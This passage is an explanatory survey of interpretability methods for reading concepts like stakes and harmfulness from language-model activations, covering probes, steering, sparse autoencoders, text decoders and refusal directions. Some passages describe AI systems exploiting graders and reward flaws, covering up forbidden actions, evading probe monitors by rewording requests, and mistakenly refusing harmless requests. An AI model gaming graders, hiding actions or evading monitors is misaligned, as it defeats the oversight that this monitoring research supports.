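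Cao and colleagues froze those probes, meaning that they kept the probe weights fitted on the original model and applied them to activations from the changed one. A frozen probe tests whether the original readout still works, while a probe refitted on the changed model tests whether the information is still there in some linear form. If an update rotated every point in the two-dimensional example by a quarter turn around the origin, the frozen direction would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a refitted one would score 0.97 again.

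In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze four kinds of safety probe and then altered the two models they read. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, did so in 43 percent. Refitting the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still in the models but lay along a different direction.

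A probe can miss many more high-stakes prompts even when its AUROC barely falls. Across all the updates, the AUROC of Duan's stakes probe fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts it caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 11.7 points. The prompts came from matched templates, so the figures may differ on real conversations.

A probe's threshold may stop working after a model update even if its direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a newer or further-trained public version. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored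 harmless prompts brought the rate back to target without new labels, but it also made the probe vulnerable to attack. When 1 percent of the stored prompts were harmful ones chosen to score highly, the reset probe caught at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe on the request's last token relies on the model having gathered what matters there. The alternative is to score every token and pool the results. For a prompt of *S* tokens with activations *h*₁ to *h*ₛ, the main options are:

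- mean: (1/*S*) Σ *w* · *h*ₜ
- maximum: the largest *w* · *h*ₜ
- learned attention: Σ *a*ₜ (*v* · *h*ₜ), where *a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σ exp(*q* · *h*ᵤ)

With learned attention, training fits two vectors, *v* and *q*. The vector *v*, which need not be the difference of means, scores each token for the concept. The vector *q* determines each token's weight *a*ₜ, and the weights sum to 1.

McKenzie and colleagues found that learned attention and averaging over tokens were among the best ways to probe for stakes, while using only the last token was consistently poor. They suggest that stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Learned attention can weight the wrong words, though. In one of their examples, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe classified the request as low-stakes because most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes".

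The choice between the mean and the maximum token score matters most when a prompt is long. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 1 for a ten-token prompt and 0.01 for a thousand-token prompt. The maximum is 10 for both, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a stray high score.

Both problems appeared when Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). They trained the probes below on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts that hid an attack request among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

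| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Learned attention within 10-token windows, then the highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The windows in the last row keep the rest of the prompt from diluting a short attack, and averaging within each window reduces the effect of a single stray token. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well overall but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

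### Probes in production

Findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers recommend pairing a probe with a language model as a second classifier. The probe classifies the clear cases alone, and the language model classifies those with middling probe scores. Sending about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

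A probe is harder to justify as the only safeguard. The best stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. Attackers can also adapt their requests to avoid detection. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attack requests as stories, the windowed probe missed 42 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent.

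Unfamiliar conditions can make a probe perform worse than chance. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary agent runs to predict wrong actions. With Qwen2.5 14B, the AUROC was 0.695 on other ordinary runs but 0.431 under an attack they call system override, where wrong actions tended to score lower than correct ones. The model's uncertainty about the words of its tool call was a better predictor under the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.758. Their probes used only the last layer, which Yeats and colleagues found may not be the best place to detect such errors.

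Probes are less sensitive to other changes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), varying the batch size and numerical precision changed the accuracy of probes on prompts by at most 0.47 percentage points. The probes in *Legible Failures* (2026), which detect when a model mixes up who has which obligation, still outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.100 under new vocabulary, new filler text and heavier interference.

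Changing a probe's input can also help it work on new data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests "anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples. When probes trained on one set of mathematics problems were tested on another, anchored probes reached an AUROC of 0.753 and standard probes reached 0.630. On data about harmful content, the two performed about equally well.

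### Steering: adding the direction

The three usual tests of whether a model uses its stakes direction support different conclusions:

| Test | Edit | If behavior changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add the stakes direction in a low-stakes run | The direction can push the model towards caution | The layer, position or strength may be wrong |
| Removal | Delete the stakes direction in a high-stakes run | The model depends on something along that direction | Another copy of the information may do the work |
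| Patching | Copy an activation from a high-stakes run into a low-stakes one | The copied activation carries something that affects the response | Other tokens or later layers may carry it |

Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) computed *v* at a middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B by subtracting the mean activation for 50 low-stakes prompts from the mean for 50 high-stakes prompts. They set *α* to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Adding the direction made answers to low-stakes questions more hesitant, and subtracting it made answers to high-stakes questions more directive.

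Their printed examples are less convincing. When asked whether to take a walk or stretch, the steered model advised thinking carefully before buying a laptop. In another example, even the unsteered answer is off topic. The method also doesn't include a random direction for comparison, so any disturbance of that size might have produced some of the change.

Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in generated stories, and a random direction shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The probe's direction gave results 18 to 34 points away from the random direction's, each time in the intended way. Without the random control, a reader might have attributed the whole shift from the unsteered model to the probe's direction. A single random direction is a weak baseline, however,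 because another could have a different effect.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used stronger controls on four models and seven behaviors, including refusal. Raj chose the layer and then the steering strength on validation data, fixed both, and measured the result on new examples. The three controls were a random direction of the same length, a direction derived from the same prompts with shuffled labels, and a direction matched on how much it disturbed the model's output on unrelated text. The learned directions changed behavior far more than any of the controls.

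Raj also limited how much accuracy the steered model could lose on three general benchmarks. On new data, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings both changed the behavior and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, compared with 72.7 percent for a limit of three points. A steering test for stakes also needs to check for lost accuracy, because a model that has become less capable overall may give hedged or confused answers that resemble caution.

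A strong steering vector can produce the intended behavior without recreating the state the model normally reaches. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes two such cases, one that made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and one that made Llama translate into Spanish. The added vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without proper examples of the task. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect.

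Cahyono and Subramanian handle this better because they added the unscaled difference of means, so *α* = 1 corresponds to the average gap between activations on their high-stakes and low-stakes prompts.

A shift towards caution also doesn't show what has changed inside the model. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model that assesses hazards. Its recall for "Red" cases rose by 0.459, but d′, which measures how well it tells those cases from others, fell by 0.480. Recall rose because the model had a lower threshold for answering "Red". Steering in either direction raised the severity that the model reported, even though the final decisions moved in opposite directions. A steered model that asks for confirmation more often may likewise have a lower threshold for asking, with no change in its estimate of the stakes.

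Failed steering is weak evidence that a concept is missing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with ordinary instructions. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and instructions to Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and instructions scored 89.1, so the model had information that steering failed to bring out.

Subtracting a direction does not always reverse the effect of adding it. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism direction raised a model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but subtracting it did not reliably make the model more selfish. Adding and subtracting a stakes direction are therefore separate tests.

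### Removal, and the case against a single direction

To remove a direction, the researcher scales it to length 1, calls it *u*, and replaces each activation with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Every activation then has the value 0 along *u*, which may be unusual for the model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) instead sets the value to *m*, its average over ordinary text, using *h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *u*) − *m*)*u*.

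After a direction is removed, a new probe may still detect the concept. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 1) separates the classes perfectly. Deleting it leaves only the difference between the two numbers, and a probe refitted on that difference still has an AUROC of 0.88. Deleting the difference of means, (2, 0), leaves only the second number, which a probe can't use here because it has the same values in both classes.

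Jiang found the same problem in small networks that track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. A probe refitted after the removal recovered its original accuracy in every case checked, even where the removal had hurt the model's performance. A model that still performs well after a removal may be using the information that remains, and if it performs badly, the edit may have disrupted one format of the information without removing the information.

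The remedy is to repeat the process, fitting a probe, removing its direction and fitting another, until no linear probe beats chance. In two pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned for these tasks, removing all of those directions reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 percent. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. Some of the same representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction. The layer where a probe decoded the state most accurately was several layers above the layer where removing a single direction reduced performance most, so a probe's best layer is a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

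Removing a single direction can still show that it affects the model's behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting one probe's direction changed the model's behavior on 18.1 percent of the test statements, while deleting random features changed it on 0.7 percent. The test does not show that the direction held all of the relevant information.

Jiang's results are evidence against the idea that a concept occupies only one direction, though they come from state tracking, not evaluative concepts. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) goes further and describes concepts in language models as curved regions of activation space. If a model arranged low, medium and high stakes along an arc, one direction could separate low from high but still misplace medium.

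*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), by contrast, argues against an encoding across several directions. Its evidence is that a simple direction separated reasoning tasks from factual recall as well as a trained probe with 1,024 weights did, to four decimal places. But a linear probe also projects activations onto a single direction, however many weights it has. The match shows that the simple direction worked as well as the trained one, and the model could still encode the same information along other directions too.

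### Patching: copying a state between runs

Patching uses activations the model produced itself, which avoids the oversized vectors of some steering experiments. Suppose a user writes "Restart the server now" in two conversations. In the first, an earlier note says that the server holds a hospital's live records, and in the second, that it holds practice data. At one layer, the researcher copies the activation at the request's last token from the hospital run into the practice run, then lets the model continue. If the model now asks for confirmation, the copied activation carried something that affects that choice.

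That something need not be stakes, since the activation also reflects the word "hospital" and everything else that differs between the notes. A narrower patch copies only the part along the stakes direction:

*h*′ = *h*(practice) + [(*h*(hospital) − *h*(practice)) · *u*]*u*

As a control, the researcher makes edits of the same size along random directions. Patching between two hospital notes that describe the same stakes in different words shows how much a change in wording affects the result.

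A patch can fail because it is applied at too late a layer. *Written Once, Read Differently* studied how a model's earlier "Yes" or "No" affects its later answers, by restoring the "Yes" state at the first answer token of a "No" conversation. At the bottom of the network, the patch reproduced the whole effect. Its effect shrank at higher layers because later tokens had already taken in information about the original answer. A patch can also fail because it changes only one layer. In Shih and colleagues' verb and translation tasks, replacing the final token's activation at one layer had less than 2 percent of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones.

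Shih and colleagues also report stronger evidence of use. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the internal value at one written state, left the visible text alone, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the new value. Among cases where the edit should have made a difference, the model did so 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in the other, compared with about 2 percent for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not forced a particular answer.

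The same standard would be hard to meet for stakes. An edit that raises the represented stakes of the practice server should make the model more careful about restarting it. The edit should also change the model's answer when the user asks which of two servers to back up first, which involves no decision to proceed or refuse.

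## Finding concepts with sparse features and text decoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already labelled. If a model represents something about the folder data_07 that no researcher thought of, such as whether another team still relies on it, a probe for fragility won't find it. Sparse autoencoders and text decoders start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts from a large learned dictionary, and a text decoder describes the activation in words. Researchers use labels later, when they pick out a part or check a description.

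### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder computes how active each feature is. For an activation *x* and feature *i*, the activity is

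*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' vectors *d*ᵢ and a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Each encoder vector *e*ᵢ and offset *b*ᵢ works much like a probe, except that no labels go into the training. The SAE learns by minimizing the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Without the factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the SAE could halve every *f*ᵢ and double every *d*ᵢ, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

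Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two features together rebuild the activation with activities of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*. The third rebuilds it alone with an activity of 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. Training therefore favors dictionaries that give common combinations their own features. A dictionary can have more features than the activation has numbers.

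Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features, 65 percent of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction therefore missed up to 35 percent of the variance, and a concept that lies mostly in that part would have no feature.

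### Finding a feature for a concept

To find a feature for fragility, a researcher can start with the matched notes about caches and databases, run the model on them, and pass the activations through the encoder. The next step is to rank the features by how much their average activity differs between the two classes:

| mean of *f*ᵢ on fragile prompts − mean of *f*ᵢ on replaceable prompts |

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ranked features this way at the last token of each prompt and trained probes on the top 16 or 128.

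The researcher then reads the texts on which a high-ranking feature is most active, because its rank doesn't show what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues drew their published examples from each feature's top 20 texts. Strong activity is a better guide to what a feature represents than weak activity. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was most active on mentions of the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Another, for transit infrastructure, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

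Language models can write the descriptions, but these need checking too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature had a correct description but was useless. It separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

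A feature can also miss cases of its concept. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet do respond to the same concept across languages, so it is worth testing each feature for this. Templeton and colleagues could check whether the concept was present when a feature was active, but found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds when the concept is present.

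Part of the difficulty is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for "dangerous" might be inactive on a request about explosives because a feature for explosives already covers it. Someone who relied on the general feature would conclude that the model had missed the danger.

### Features that track the input and features that push words

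Some features mainly track the input text, such as one that is active on every note about a sole surviving copy. Others mainly make particular next words more likely, such as "Sorry" or "Wait". If the model hesitates on every fragile prompt, both kinds will be more active on those prompts, so ranking features by average activity can't separate them. This confusion is most likely at the template's last token.

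To measure how well a feature tracks the input, a researcher uses texts with known content and counts how often the concept is present when the feature is active (specificity) and how often the feature is active when the concept is present (sensitivity). The texts should lead the model to different next actions. In the crossed design for the deletion command, a feature for fragility should be active in both database cells, whether the right decision is to run the command or hold it.

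The quickest way to estimate a feature's effect on the output is to use the vector *u* with which the model scores a word at its last step. Raising feature *i* by an amount *a* directly changes that word's score by about *a*(*u* · *d*ᵢ). If *u* · *d*ᵢ is 2 for "Sorry" and −1 for "Done", raising the feature by 3 adds about 6 to the score of "Sorry" and subtracts about 3 from the score of "Done".

This shortcut leaves out everything the later layers do with the feature. A fuller test is to steer the model with the feature and compare the output with that of an unedited run. The Jacobian lens falls between the two. It reads out concepts at middle layers using an average of many Jacobians, tables of how small changes at one point in a network alter values further on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their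 version fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

A single feature can pass both kinds of test. Templeton and colleagues accepted an interpretation of a feature only if the concept was reliably present when the feature was active and changing the feature produced related behavior.

### Sparse features compared with plain probes

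Researchers had good reason to expect SAE features to make better detectors, because a probe restricted to 16 meaningful features can fit fewer chance patterns than one with thousands of weights.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they compared several kinds of classifier and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the five standard methods slightly lowered the average test score, although an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the tasks. SAE probes didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When training data was mislabelled, they did no better than logistic regression, and they often did worse than it on test data unlike the training data.

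An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE features on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues could produce a similar impression by giving the SAE more of the prompt to work with than its competitor:

| SAE probe | Plain probe | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each feature's highest activity over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
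| Whichever of these two did better in validation | Last token or learned attention, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

The SAE features did best where the labels were unreliable. Three language models checked a sample of labels from a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and by majority vote marked 25 percent as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate overall. An SAE is trained without the labels, so its features may be less affected by labellers' mistakes. That could help with a concept such as reversibility, which even careful raters apply differently.

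Harmful intent is closer to the concepts of interest here. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors for it on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on new jailbreaks. Plain linear probes performed nearly perfectly and SAE-based ones did worse. But the probes that Wang and colleagues tested failed on another kind of unfamiliar data, harmful prompts from new collections.

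Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even if an SAE had split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe. Marks argued that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones to include. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implied the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

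Both points seem right, because they concern different goals. The results are strong evidence against using current SAE features in place of a probe when good labels exist, but weaker evidence about what the model represents. Another participant in the discussion observed that the model's own concept might overlap almost entirely with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent and still differ from it. A trained probe would fit the benchmark's definition, while the SAE feature might be closer to the model's concept.

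A follow-up to the sparse probing study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, leaves open whether a future form of SAE will do better. Others question the need for a separate dictionary. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes work in which the company Goodfire argues that the individual neurons in a model's MLPs are already fairly interpretable. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

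### Training a model to describe activations

An SAE can only describe an activation with the entries in its dictionary, and someone has to work out what each entry means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text in place of the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only that text and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible.

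A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation, because it has never received one as input. The researchers therefore started with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a model would be "thinking about" at each cut, and trained both copies on the pairs of activations and descriptions. This gives the NLA a readable style, but also whatever biases Opus has about how models work.

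In the next stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to predict the original activations from those explanations. The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

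This score does not measure whether an explanation is true. The two copies could in principle have developed a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What text decoders add, and what they invent

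The main advantage of these methods is that nobody has to name the concept first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model's reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. Researchers probably would not have thought to train a probe for "this user is really a Russian speaker" beforehand.

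An auditing test gives a rough measure of how much an NLA helps. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3 percent of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features pointed to separate habits, including the chocolate, but not to their common cause.

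The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the same documents about the supposed flaws. It might have supplied the motive from its own knowledge when an activation contained only a hint of it. The same error could occur with any evaluative concept. If an activation in the folder example encodes "delete" and "backup failed" but no judgement about them, a verbalizer could still infer "risk of permanent loss" and describe a concept that the original model had not represented. A linear probe has far less capacity to make such an inference.

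NLA explanations also contain confabulations, or false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

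These checks all concern the text the model was given, where a reader can look up the answer. Checking a claim about the model's own assessment requires an experiment. In one, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers took the explanations of the model's activations at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then turned the original and edited explanations back into activations and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Because the edit changed the description of the situation without naming an answer, the result is some evidence that the explanation had captured a belief the model used in its choice. But the original behavior was fragile and didn't reproduce through Anthropic's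 public interface.

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes and SAEs need much less compute at that scale.

### Awareness of being graded

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 applies all three methods to the concept of being graded. During training on coding tasks, the model sometimes seemed aware that its work would be graded, usually without mentioning it. The analysis used a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

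The researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's writing in each transcript and ran an NLA on them. Another Claude model judged whether the explanations showed awareness of a grader, and whether the model being studied was merely noting the grader or trying to exploit it. Awareness was more common in tasks that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit, and attempts to exploit the grader appeared almost only in those tasks.

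Because NLAs confabulate, the researchers checked the result with contrastive probes. They recorded the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of versions that added, for example, that this was a training episode to be graded on correctness. They used the difference as a direction and measured how closely the activations at the same 50 tokens matched it. The match was stronger in the more exploitable tasks and, within those tasks, in the transcripts that the NLA method had flagged.

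The second comparison is more convincing because the two groups of tasks in the first differ in many ways besides grading. The direction may also partly reflect the mention of training rather than grading. Still, if the verbalizer's output were confabulated, there would be no obvious reason for it to match a simple difference of activations.

The researchers could not use SAEs to measure awareness of being graded. Either the dictionary had no suitable feature, or their method of interpreting features failed to identify it. Anthropic suspects that both problems arise because this awareness is a complex concept built from simpler ones. "Risky because the backup has failed" is also built from simpler concepts, so the lack of a feature for it would be weak evidence that a model doesn't represent it.

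An NLA and a probe may not agree on other concepts. The same system card measures awareness of being tested, as opposed to graded, with contrastive probes, NLAs and direct questions to the model. All three gave high rates of this awareness in Anthropic's automated behavioral tests, but the measurements were only weakly correlated. The methods may measure different aspects of the concept, or some may be unreliable.

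### The turn towards monitoring

Both companies behind these comparisons have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes.

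One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a growing need to investigate misbehavior. AI systems, including Claude, have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such cases often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic had already used NLAs for such investigations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release.

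## Separating harmfulness from refusal by position in the prompt

An agent about to delete the only copy of a folder will often ask the user to confirm, so a probe trained on dangerous and harmless deletions could be detecting either the danger or the agent's upcoming question. Researchers have studied this problem most closely with harmful requests, which chat models usually refuse. To tell harmfulness from refusal, they need cases where a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

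### A direction that governs refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and found in each a single direction that governed refusal. Adding it to the activations made a model refuse harmless requests, and refusal of harmful requests depended on it. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later identified several refusal directions that work independently of one another in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

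Arditi and colleagues computed their direction as a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, at a template token after the request. *COSMIC* (2025) also looks for refusal directions at these tokens, explaining that it chose them because they carry less information about the request's content and are close to the point where the model computes the first word of its answer.

That subtraction uses the labels "harmful" and "harmless", not "refused" and "answered". The calculation doesn't determine whether the resulting direction represents harmfulness or refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers often assumed that it represented harmfulness and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. Steering a model with this direction until it refuses a harmless request doesn't show which of the two it represents, because the model would also refuse if steering made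 it represent the request as harmful.

### Two tokens and four groups of requests

Refusal depends heavily on the template tokens that follow a request, even though those tokens add no information about its content and the request's last token can already draw on the whole request. This led Zhao and colleagues to compare what the activations encode at the request's last token and at the template's last token.

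They used chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and plain requests without any jailbreak. They sorted the requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, which gave four groups. Refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests served as reference groups. If *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₐ are the mean activations of these two groups at some layer and token, the position of another request with activation *h* is

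*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *μ*ᵣ) − cos(*h*, *μ*ₐ)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive *s* means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

The reference groups can't show what a token encodes, because they differ in both harmfulness and response. The informative requests are those on which the model behaved wrongly:

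| Request | Expected *s* if the token encodes harmfulness | Expected *s* if the token encodes the response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Negative | Positive |

At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones, which matches the middle column. At the template's last token, the pattern reversed, which matches the right-hand column.

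When the model refused a harmless request, its activations at the request's last token still resembled those of other harmless requests. Refused harmless requests often contain alarming words, so a detector of alarming words would have grouped them with the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the model as refusing these requests while internally believing them harmless. "Believing" here means only that the activation is closer to the harmless reference group than to the harmful one.

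Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests lie among the activations for the harmless task requested, such as translation or summarizing. The directions of these refusals vary by task, while refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks. If the model were simply mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones, both kinds of refusal should look similar in the activations.

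Zhao and colleagues also examined the last three tokens of the request and every template token after it. The request's last token was the only position where both informative groups fell on the side expected for harmfulness in all three models.

The researchers also raise an objection to their own reading of the template's last token. That token may encode harmfulness too, and the model may have answered some harmful requests because it misjudged them. This would produce the same groups. The activations would have to encode the correct classification at the request's last token and the wrong one a few tokens later, which is possible because each template token passes through all the layers again. Grouping alone cannot rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

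### Asking for a verdict

Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the request's last token, and took a refusal direction from the template's last token. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers needed a task in which a model that detects harm would respond with something other than a refusal.

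Their solution was to wrap each request in a question. The prompt states what the user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Harm now calls for an agreeable word, and "No", which resembles a refusal, means that the request is harmless. The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with two requests:

| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
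|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" |

The harmfulness direction cannot just be a push towards refusing, because adding it produced the word least like a refusal. It also changed the verdict both ways, as a representation of harm should.

The bottom right cell is the best evidence about the refusal direction. If that direction made a request seem more harmful, the answer about the bomb should have stayed "Certainly". Instead it changed to "No", which means the bomb could do no harm. The direction evidently pushed the model towards "No", whatever that meant in context.

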